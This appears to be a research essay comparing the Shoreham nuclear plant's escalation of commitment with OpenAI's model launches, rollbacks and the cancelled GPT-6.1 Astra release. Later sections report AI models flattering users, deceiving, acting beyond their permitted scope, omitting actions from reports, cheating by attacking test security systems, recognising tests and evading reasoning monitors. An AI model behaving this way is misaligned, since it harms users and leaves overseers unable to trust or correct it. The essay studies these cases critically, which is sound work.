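The main obstacle was evacuation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely and withdrew from the planning. LILCO wrote its own plan. In August 1985 it ran the reactor at up to 5% of capacity, which made parts of the plant radioactive. According to LILCO officials, managers thought a full license was likely and more delay would only add to the cost.

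Public opinion then turned further against the company. LILCO responded slowly after a hurricane cut off power in September 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986. That July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body with the power to buy LILCO or its assets and close Shoreham. Under a settlement of February 1989, LILCO agreed to hand over the plant for $1. The NRC issued a full operating license on April 21, 1989, even though the plant was due to close. LIPA finished dismantling the reactor in 1994.

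### Four kinds of cause

Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because nearly all research on escalation had been about individuals. They had already studied Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver whose public budget rose by 435% in less than five years. From that case they developed a model in which different causes of escalation become important at different times. Winch (2013), in *Escalation in major projects*, summarizes that psychological causes are stronger early on, while social and structural ones grow as more resources go in and cancellation would mean a larger loss. Ross and Staw concluded that Shoreham supported a model of this kind.

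In the 1960s, demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10% a year, and LILCO expected a larger reactor to produce power more cheaply. The first overruns did not prove that the plan was bad. Gely (1998) reviews the model's causes of escalation in *Of Sinking and Escalating* and points out that people are more likely to escalate when they can't tell a temporary setback from a permanent problem. LILCO blamed most of its overruns on new federal safety rules. That may be correct, but after several rounds of new rules, a company should expect more of them.

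Psychological causes, such as self-justification, start to take effect when bad results arrive. Gely adds that people feel a greater need to justify a choice if colleagues opposed it from the start. Social causes, such as the fear of losing credibility, are stronger when many people are watching, as they were with LILCO. About 15,000 people demonstrated at Shoreham in June 1979.

Finally, the project becomes part of the organization. Departments, suppliers and outside allies depend on it, and it may come to define the company. Gely repeats Staw and Ross's example of the airline Pan Am, which sold its profitable hotel chain and its New York headquarters building but kept flying routes that lost money. LILCO had planned further reactors on Long Island, so abandoning Shoreham would also have meant giving up that strategy.

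The model is plausible, but one case can't show which cause was operating at a given moment. The 1985 test could have been self-justification, an attempt to save face or a reasonable bet on getting the license. The original estimate may also have been dishonest, though there is no direct evidence that LILCO lied about Shoreham. Winch describes research by Flyvbjerg and colleagues on 258 transport projects, which went over budget by 28% on average. They argued that honest mistakes would put projects under budget as often as over, and that promoters had therefore understated costs to win approval. Promoters who do this expect costs to rise, so they aren't escalating when it happens. But the people providing the money may be, and Winch suggests that the deception depends on them.

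### Before anyone had decided to run the plant

All four kinds of cause could operate before the NRC decided on the license, but they did not affect everyone equally. LILCO had chosen the plant in 1965, so it had more reason to justify the project than the county did, which may be one reason the county could change sides. But money that someone else has spent can also influence people. South Shore Press's *Cautionary Tale of Long Island's Last Big Power Project* describes one county legislator who held out for the plant. He argued that a growing population needed it, and he objected to throwing away the hundreds of millions of dollars already invested.

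Economic and political causes can make a project hard to stop even if nobody made an earlier decision. As construction continued, even a neutral regulator would have faced a plant that cost less and less to finish. The NRC recorded a petition from opponents who wanted a new cost-benefit analysis before the NRC extended the construction permit. The same plant can fail such an analysis early in construction and pass it later, so the timing matters a great deal.

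Suppose a plant costs 1,000, paid in ten equal installments, and is worth 800 once it runs. Nobody should start it. After two installments, the remaining cost is 800, so finishing is as good as stopping. Each later installment makes finishing more worthwhile. If stopping also costs 100 in cancellation fees and cleanup, the owner reaches the point where finishing is as good as stopping after one installment. Bowen and Radzicki (1991) argue in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* that costs that arise only if a project stops may be crucial to the decision to continue.

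At Shoreham, many people besides LILCO's managers had come to depend on the plant. Lenders had financed years of construction. A local contractors' association went to court to overturn the settlement that closed the plant, and the federal government joined one of the other challenges. Local authorities collected property tax on the site long before the plant was finished, and a court later found that they had overassessed LILCO by $78 million between 1976 and 1983. Payments in place of property tax continued after the reactor was gone and were budgeted at $61.3 million for 1995. An AI data center could also become hard to close if a town comes to rely on it for revenue, even if its owner no longer needs it.

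The economist Brian Arthur described such processes in general terms in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If one gets far enough ahead by chance, even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, and it takes the whole market, even if it is the worse technology. One of Arthur's examples was the light-water reactor, the type LILCO built, which had an early advantage because the US Navy used it in submarines. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) applied the idea to fossil fuels, arguing that industrial economies are locked into them because technologies and institutions developed together and support each other. Liebowitz and Margolis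 object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that people claim harmful lock-in too readily. They argue that a choice that turns out badly was not necessarily a mistake given what people knew, and that if a much better alternative exists, someone can often profit by arranging the switch.

### Who would pay for stopping

Regulation made the cost of stopping different for LILCO than for Long Island as a whole. American utilities generally recover a plant's cost through customers' rates once it is in service, if regulators agree that they spent the money prudently. If they abandon the plant, shareholders may have to absorb much of the loss. In December 1985 New York's Public Service Commission barred LILCO from charging customers for $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost, which the commission blamed on mismanagement. The other $4.2 billion had also been spent, but LILCO could still hope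 to recover it from customers by running the plant. Its shareholders therefore had a good reason to care about that money, apart from the sunk cost fallacy.

The financing costs were similar. By the mid-1980s they came to about $30 million a month, so about every ten weeks they added as much as LILCO had once expected to pay for the entire plant. Delay was expensive for LILCO because an operating plant would bring in revenue to pay the interest. But running the plant would not have canceled the debt, and somebody had to pay the interest on money already borrowed whether or not Shoreham produced electricity.

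The 1989 settlement made stopping affordable for LILCO. The company gave up the plant, but customers would still pay the $4.2 billion, spread over 40 years. Regulators allowed a rate increase of 5.4%, followed by two more of 5%, to restore LILCO's finances. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32% of the average bill, or $424 for a typical household. Shareholders bore the $1.4 billion and went without dividends for five years, a loss LILCO valued at about $1 billion more.

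Opposition alone had not stopped the plant. The county's refusal to help with evacuation delayed the license, but federal officials tested LILCO's own plan in 1986 and approved it without the county. LIPA could threaten a takeover, but LILCO's board rejected all three of its offers in 1988. The company agreed to give up the plant once the state offered terms that protected most of its investment.

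Being an outsider probably also helped LIPA. Gunia and colleagues asked students to take over a failing investment from someone else. Students first asked to imagine that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into it than those told to stay objective. The three experiments had only 33 to 55 participants each, but they suggest that a new executive who identifies with a predecessor may not be much better than the predecessor at stopping. LIPA had no predecessor to defend, and the law that created it barred it from running a nuclear plant.

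### Was it irrational to continue?

The best time to stop was probably around 1973, when LILCO got its construction permit. The estimate had more than quadrupled in six years, but LILCO had not yet spent most of the money. In a hypothetical case that Gely based on Ross and Staw's account, the company had spent over $80 million by this point, more than the original estimate for the whole plant. If LILCO had spent a similar amount, stopping would have wasted about a seventh of the new $560 million budget. However, oil prices roughly quadrupled that winter, which made a nuclear plant look more valuable. Continuing could have been reasonable if the plant had cost what LILCO estimated. But the estimate had already risen three times, so the company had good reason to expect a fourth increase.

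A company can lose billions on a project even if its managers ignore sunk costs. Suppose a finished plant is worth $2 billion, and managers always believe they need only $1 billion more to complete it. They spend the billion, then find they need another. Each decision to continue is correct if the estimate is correct, but after five rounds they have spent $5 billion. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a model in which investment continues past the point where benefits equal costs, even though nobody makes a decision error. In my example, a better forecast would prevent the loss, but telling managers to ignore past spending would not help because they already do.

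The low-power test of 1985 is harder to defend, because it made abandonment more expensive. Dismantling the reactor later cost $181.5 million and disposing of the contaminated fuel $115 million, about $300 million in all. Gely cites Ross and Staw's finding that the plant's salvage value, never high, was zero after the first tests. If testing early let LILCO open a successful plant ten months sooner, it would have saved ten months of financing costs at $30 million each. That saving would roughly equal the loss if the plant never opened, so the test made sense only if the plant was more likely than not to open. These are rough figures, and some of the cleanup might have been necessary anyway. LILCO's managers correctly expected to get a license but wrongly assumed that it would be enough to run the plant.

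Official verdicts on LILCO differ. The legislature called LILCO's decisions to start and continue Shoreham "imprudent", but it was writing a law to close the plant. The Public Service Commission attributed a quarter of the cost to mismanagement. The New York State Comptroller thought LILCO could, in hindsight, have avoided the debacle, but cautioned that a fair judgment had to consider the circumstances at the time.

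It isn't certain that closing the plant was right. By 1989 LILCO had paid for nearly everything needed to run it, so the case for continuing may have been stronger than at any earlier date. The New York Court of Appeals noted a study commissioned by LIPA, which found that rates would be lower without Shoreham. But rates depend on how a settlement divides the costs, and LIPA was not neutral. On the other hand, LILCO itself later said that Long Island would need no additional capacity until 2005 at the earliest, which suggests that the plant's power was worth less than its planners had expected.

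### Projects that stopped early

Shoreham is famous because it went so badly. Studying such cases will turn up escalation, but it reveals little about how often construction makes a project hard to stop. The essay *sunk cost* raises a similar doubt about well-known business anecdotes, which rarely contain enough information to show that a decision was a mistake. Shoreham's cost overrun was also far larger than the 28% average for the transport projects Flyvbjerg studied.

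LILCO dropped other nuclear projects before it started building them. It proposed a reactor at Lloyd Harbor in 1969 and gave up the following year after residents objected. It planned two reactors at Jamesport, set them aside in the late 1970s and abandoned the site in 1980. The contrast with Shoreham fits the idea that construction makes stopping harder, but Jamesport's reactors were not due until 1988 and 1990, so LILCO also had less need of them. Construction does not always prevent a utility from stopping, either. By the mid-1990s the Washington Public Power Supply System was planning to demolish four full-size nuclear plants that it had never finished. A fair test would start with every reactor that utilities ordered and compare how far each had got when its prospects worsened.

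## GPT-4o: a launch, a rollback and a retirement

LILCO could build a reactor but needed a regulator's permission to run it. OpenAI needed no such permission to launch GPT-4o, the model that was to power ChatGPT, in May 2024. The year before, it had promised the White House that it would test new models for safety, but the pledge was voluntary. OpenAI was both preparing the launch and running the main tests, and it decided what the results meant. Over the next two years, it withdrew an April 2025 update to the model within days of releasing it and later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which took two attempts.

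### The launch, May 2024

Most of what outsiders know about the launch comes from a Washington Post report of July 2024, which the Sun Journal carried in full. The Post's four sources, all anonymous, were three people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and employees received invitations to a launch party before testing began. The team was using a new testing protocol on a major model for the first time, and it squeezed the evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

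OpenAI also had a fallback in case the tests turned up anything alarming. In April, when the preparedness representative realized that time would be short, he and senior executives agreed that OpenAI would in that case launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the evaluations for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time.

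OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, to meet its White House commitments. It had also held back some multimedia features for more safety work. One of these was the voice feature, which OpenAI postponed to the fall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The preparedness representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests but didn't want to work that way again.

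The single week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had also recruited outside red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes a passage from the model's safety report that says they had access to unfinished versions from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes this as several months of access before deployment, which is generous unless it includes the features that came out later.

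On the public evidence, OpenAI did not override its tests. Nobody has reported a test result that warranted a delay, and many employees expected the model to pass. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but the Post quotes him on the company's culture, not on any particular result.

The fallback plan suggests that OpenAI had already decided to launch a version in May and had left open only which one. This was better than having no plan, because the company could have acted on a bad result without canceling the event. But the plan would have helped only with problems that the earlier version did not share. If both versions had been unsafe, the executives would still have had to choose between postponing the launch and disregarding the test results, with the invitations already sent.

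Even if the date didn't change how OpenAI responded to the evidence, it may have made the evidence less reliable. In the earlier example of a prepared launch, the tests come back good six times in ten, and the model is then 95% likely to be safe. This means the tests catch 16 of every 19 unsafe models. Suppose that rushed tests catch only half of the unsafe models and raise as many false alarms as before. A good result now means the model is about 86% likely to be safe. That is still above the company's bar of 77.5%, so the company follows its own rule and releases the model. Out of 100 such models, it would release nine or ten unsafe ones instead of three. Preparing the launch was worth 12 with the full tests, but it loses about 8 with the rushed ones.

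Standard tests may lose little on a compressed schedule if enough people run them at once, but unexpected results are harder to handle quickly. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed. They will therefore mostly find problems they already knew how to look for. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the compressed schedule weakened the GPT-4o tests this much, or at all.

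### The update of April 2025

OpenAI had no test for GPT-4o's best-known problem, sycophancy. By April 2025 the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The next update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains their combined effect.

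OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Experienced employees also talked to the model. Some thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

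OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

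The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. In training, OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up and penalizing it for those they gave a thumbs-down. The company also looks at these ratings when it tests an update on a small group. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, even if it does so by flattery. The expert testers were judging something else, so their doubts deserved more weight than a few dissenting opinions usually would. OpenAI similarly concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its measurements.

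Preparation may have pushed OpenAI toward launching the update, but misplaced trust in the measurements probably explains more of the decision. OpenAI asked whether the testers' doubts were strong enough to stop the update, so it was treating release as the default. If it had asked whether the evidence was strong enough to replace a version that already worked, the same doubts might have been enough to prevent the launch. The update was also finished by then, and the completion effect would have favored release. But a company that trusts numbers more than hunches would have made the same mistake with an update it had barely started. OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account, and the old version was still running, so waiting would have caused little disruption.

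There was also a reasonable case for trying the update and watching what happened. Koh and Sanguanmoo's learning by doing is less risky when a company can reverse a change, and OpenAI reversed this one within five days. However, the rollback could restore only the software. It could not undo decisions users might have made with the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused enough on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

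Afterwards, OpenAI changed its launch process. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good. It started adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Under these rules, testers with a bad feeling about a model could stop its launch. But OpenAI did not specify how strong their doubts had to be, so people who wanted to launch could still argue that a given hunch was too weak.

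### Taking the model away

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After many users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

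OpenAI prepared better for its second attempt. It used the feedback to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and gave users more control over how warm and enthusiastic the models were. On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) describes how many users expressed their grief on Reddit, but this time OpenAI kept to its date. The model remained available through the API, which other companies use to build it into their own products.

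The 0.1% figure makes the remaining demand look smaller than it was. Only paying subscribers could choose between models at the time, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, most of them could not have picked GPT-4o. The figure also amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

Technically, OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o in August as easily as it had rolled back the update in April. But the April rollback restored a familiar version after only a few days, while the August retirement took away a model that had been available for 15 months. Some users had organized their work around it, and others had become attached to it. Their reliance and attachment created a form of lock-in, making a release that had been easy to reverse hard to undo.

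With the figures from the earlier example, one can work out how much this changes the decision. Once a model is out, there are no launch costs left to pay. Suppose that the gains and harms are all still to come, and that withdrawing the model costs the company *w* in lost customers and goodwill. If *p* is the probability that the model is safe, keeping it is better than withdrawing it when

*p* > (300 − *w*) / 400.

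If withdrawal costs nothing, the company should keep the model running only if it is more than 75% sure the model is safe. If withdrawal costs 60, the threshold falls to 60%. The same company needed to be 77.5% sure before launching, so if new evidence leaves it 70% sure, it will keep running a model that it would have refused to release.

Part of this shift is justified even from society's point of view, because taking away a tool that users depend on causes a real loss, unlike the cancellation fee in the earlier example. But an angry minority can harm a company more than the withdrawal harms the users. Some of the attachment may also come from the same behavior that makes a model worrying. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. If people like a model because it agrees with them, a company will find it hardest to withdraw the model when it has the most reason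 to.

GPT-4o's retirement suggests that preparation can make withdrawing a model easier, much as it makes launching one easier. Advance notice and a replacement that people like both reduce *w*, and a company could start on both when it releases a model, before it has any reason to withdraw it. The retirement can't show how OpenAI would respond if users protested against a withdrawal it thought necessary for safety, because the company's stated reasons were usage and better replacements, not danger.

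### How long testing takes

In April 2025, about two weeks before the sycophancy update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Chivers (2025) summarized the report in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gave more details. Evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 but sometimes got less than a week for newer models. One tester called this reckless and argued that more capable models needed more caution.

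OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model. OpenAI said they were almost identical to the final models.

The public record on outside testers is patchy. In the table below, the figures up to GPT-5.5 come from a compilation that miclchen made with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked. The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tests models for biological risks, while METR, another independent evaluator, mainly tests what they can do on their own.

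| OpenAI model | Release | Time for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 10 weeks before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days to 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |
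| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 18 days (SecureBio) |

Testing times fell sharply after GPT-4 and GPT-4o but haven't kept falling. Since late 2024, the known periods have ranged from about one to three weeks. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the testers did different work and OpenAI's own staff may have spent longer. Other companies give testers no more time. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch. By comparison, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks.

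A short testing period can leave important questions unanswered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, the UK institute found a way around OpenAI's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI released their models with these questions still open. If only a bad result can stop a launch, an unfinished test has the same effect as a good one, so a company that wants to launch has little reason to allow more time.

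But a few weeks can be enough when testers report early and the developer can fix the problem quickly. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent its first findings four days later. The model had refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders when OpenAI's separate biology filters were switched off. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had already refused every such request, so the fix added a second layer of protection.

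OpenAI has also taken longer when its own tests raised concerns. In the summer of 2026, it concluded after a few days of internal testing that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It then spent several weeks on further tests and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), decided that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards before release. On September 3 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, starting with a limited set of organizations (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Later that month, it called off the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

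## GPT-6.1 Astra: a prepared release that was cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 as the new model behind ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

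OpenAI had to choose between keeping the launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra and heeding a bad test result, and it cancelled the launch. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it never faced that choice with GPT-4o. The cancellation is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a company will release whatever it has prepared, though how strong depends on what OpenAI lost by cancelling.

### What went wrong in the tests

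Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether a model stays within its permitted scope and the other of how it reports its actions.

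Suppose someone asks an AI agent to clear old files out of one folder. The agent also deletes files in another folder and leaves this out of its summary. The user could have restored the files if the agent had reported deleting them, so the two failings together are worse than either alone.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But people who leave more work to an agent see less of what it does, so the same improvement made the model's failings more dangerous.

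OpenAI had only just made progress on these problems. On September 1, it called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and said it had focused on keeping the model within its authorized scope. In one test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A successor that did worse at staying within scope would have reversed part of an improvement OpenAI had advertised four weeks earlier.

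OpenAI also had rules that applied to the result. After the sycophancy update of 2025, it had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. Jain could also point to a decline from a known model, whereas the testers who disliked the 2025 update had only a vague feeling that something was off. After several security incidents involving AI agents that summer, OpenAI was under pressure to show that it could control its models.

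### How much it cost to stop

OpenAI's spending on GPT-6.1 Astra is not public, but the training schedule offers some clues. In August the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this type of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI held back a larger run for future versions of Astra until August 28. If that run produced GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI canceled the model only a month after restarting training.

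OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new security standards that had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI lost little of this investment when it canceled one version, because the next version could use the same secure systems.

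OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the October date either. Most outsiders learned of it from the news that the company had dropped it, so the cancellation broke no public promise, though some customers may have known the date privately. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September 3, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna had followed the week before the cancellation. OpenAI also went ahead with other 6.1 models. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it released GPT-6.1 Sol at its DevDay event. It published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26.

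A company in this position can afford to be strict. In the earlier example, where a safe release brings in 100 and an unsafe one costs 300, the bar is 75% once the launch costs are paid. Now suppose an older model already earns most of the money and a successor is a few weeks away, so that releasing this version adds only 10. If an unsafe model would still cost 300, release pays when

*p* > 300 / 310 ≈ 97%.

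Bias does not necessarily change the outcome. If cancelling feels to the executives like a loss of 20, they will release the model when they are more than about 90% sure. That threshold is too low, but still much higher than the 75% an unbiased company would require if it had nothing else to sell. OpenAI could therefore have been quite strongly inclined to launch GPT-6.1 Astra and still have cancelled it.

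This reasoning assumes that the harm would come quickly. If it built up over time, a model on sale for only a few weeks would cause less. If the potential harm fell from 300 to 30 along with the benefit, the threshold would return to 75%. But an agent that deletes data or breaks into another system can do serious damage in a day, so the stricter threshold probably fits this case better.

The cancellation is also some evidence against a strong completion effect, because OpenAI gave up a model that was nearly ready. But its staff may have thought of Astra as the project and 6.1 as one version of it. They could then stop without feeling that they had wasted their work, since much of it would go into the next version, whereas LILCO had no other plant where it could reuse what it had built at Shoreham.

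Stopping was commercially risky. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a company trying to regain the initiative, and a few weeks without its best model could have driven customers away. But the public cancellation also made OpenAI look careful at a time when many people doubted that it was.

One halt is also weak evidence of how a company usually behaves. The company discussed earlier, which overrides bad news so often (43% of the time) that preparing early is no longer worthwhile, still stops in 57% of cases. A company that never overrides bad news is less than twice as likely to produce a single cancellation like this one. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a prepared company doesn't always go ahead, but it doesn't rule out that a company goes ahead far too often.

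### What OpenAI released instead

For customers, the cancellation amounted to a short delay. GPT-6.1 Astra had been planned for October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after the planned date. SecureBio's testers had received GPT-6.2 Astra four weeks after the cancellation.

They also got a stronger model than the one they had. Rojas reports that, on a benchmark of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. It also scored 22 points higher on a test of exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards against misuse for hacking. It was OpenAI's first public release to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

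It is less clear how far OpenAI fixed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the new model's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two 6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those for agents. This suggests that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem with scope, or that the new model never had it. But the 6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

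That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests may differ, and the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may well have been more honest than the canceled one. Still, OpenAI can't have required a new model to match its predecessor on every measure. That would be impractical, because a model given dozens of tests will score slightly worse on some of them by chance, so somebody has to decide which declines matter.

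Preparation could affect that judgment more the second time. Canceling GPT-6.2 Astra as well would have left OpenAI with its September model for longer, perhaps until the following year. The benefit of a release was larger than in September, and a company that properly weighed this would lower its threshold for releasing somewhat. Executives who were tired of waiting would also lower it, and outsiders couldn't tell from the release which reason had applied.

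A pass on a later attempt is also weaker evidence of safety if the model has changed little between attempts. In the earlier example, an unsafe model has about a 16% chance of passing its tests. If the company makes a superficial change and tests it again, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 29%, assuming the two results are independent. Thorough retraining would avoid this problem if it fixed the cause of the failure rather than just teaching the model what the tests measure.

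This last possibility is hard to rule out for GPT-6.2 Astra. It showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground if alignment scores stay the same while tests become more misleading and the challenge grows. The scores don't prove him right, but they are a reason not to assume that models with equal results are equally safe.

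The day after the launch, OpenAI described its wider changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* and acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The timing of the Astra models fits this. GPT-6.2 came 75 days after GPT-6, whereas an October launch would have come 28 to 58 days after it. The company also set out safeguards for three stages. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. When staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For the public release, it adds protections against misuse.

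According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a model gets online anyway. It can also cut off a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures limit the damage a misbehaving model can do during development and make stopping easier. They don't make a model report its work more honestly, so they can't explain what OpenAI did about the deception.

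### Other models that companies held back

OpenAI's other public halts were also delays. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, it postponed a model with downloadable weights for the second time that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Chief executive Sam Altman wanted more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. Waiting was more useful than it would have been for a model on OpenAI's own servers, because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI released the model in August.

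When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, it said it would release the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. The slowdown was a harder test of OpenAI's restraint than the September cancellation in one respect, because GPT-6 Astra was not yet on sale. But according to OpenAI's public statements, only the timing and the safeguards were undecided.

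Anthropic waited longer with its first model. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and released Claude in March 2023. According to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic decided to use the model for safety research first and did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

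Anthropic may have lost far more through this restraint than OpenAI did through the September cancellation, since ChatGPT won a huge audience in the meantime, although nobody could have known that in the spring of 2022. Anthropic had a finished model but not much of a launch to cancel, because it was a young research company with no product on sale and no customers waiting for an upgrade. The case shows that a company can leave a working model unreleased for most of a year, but it is weak evidence about what happens after a company has prepared a launch.

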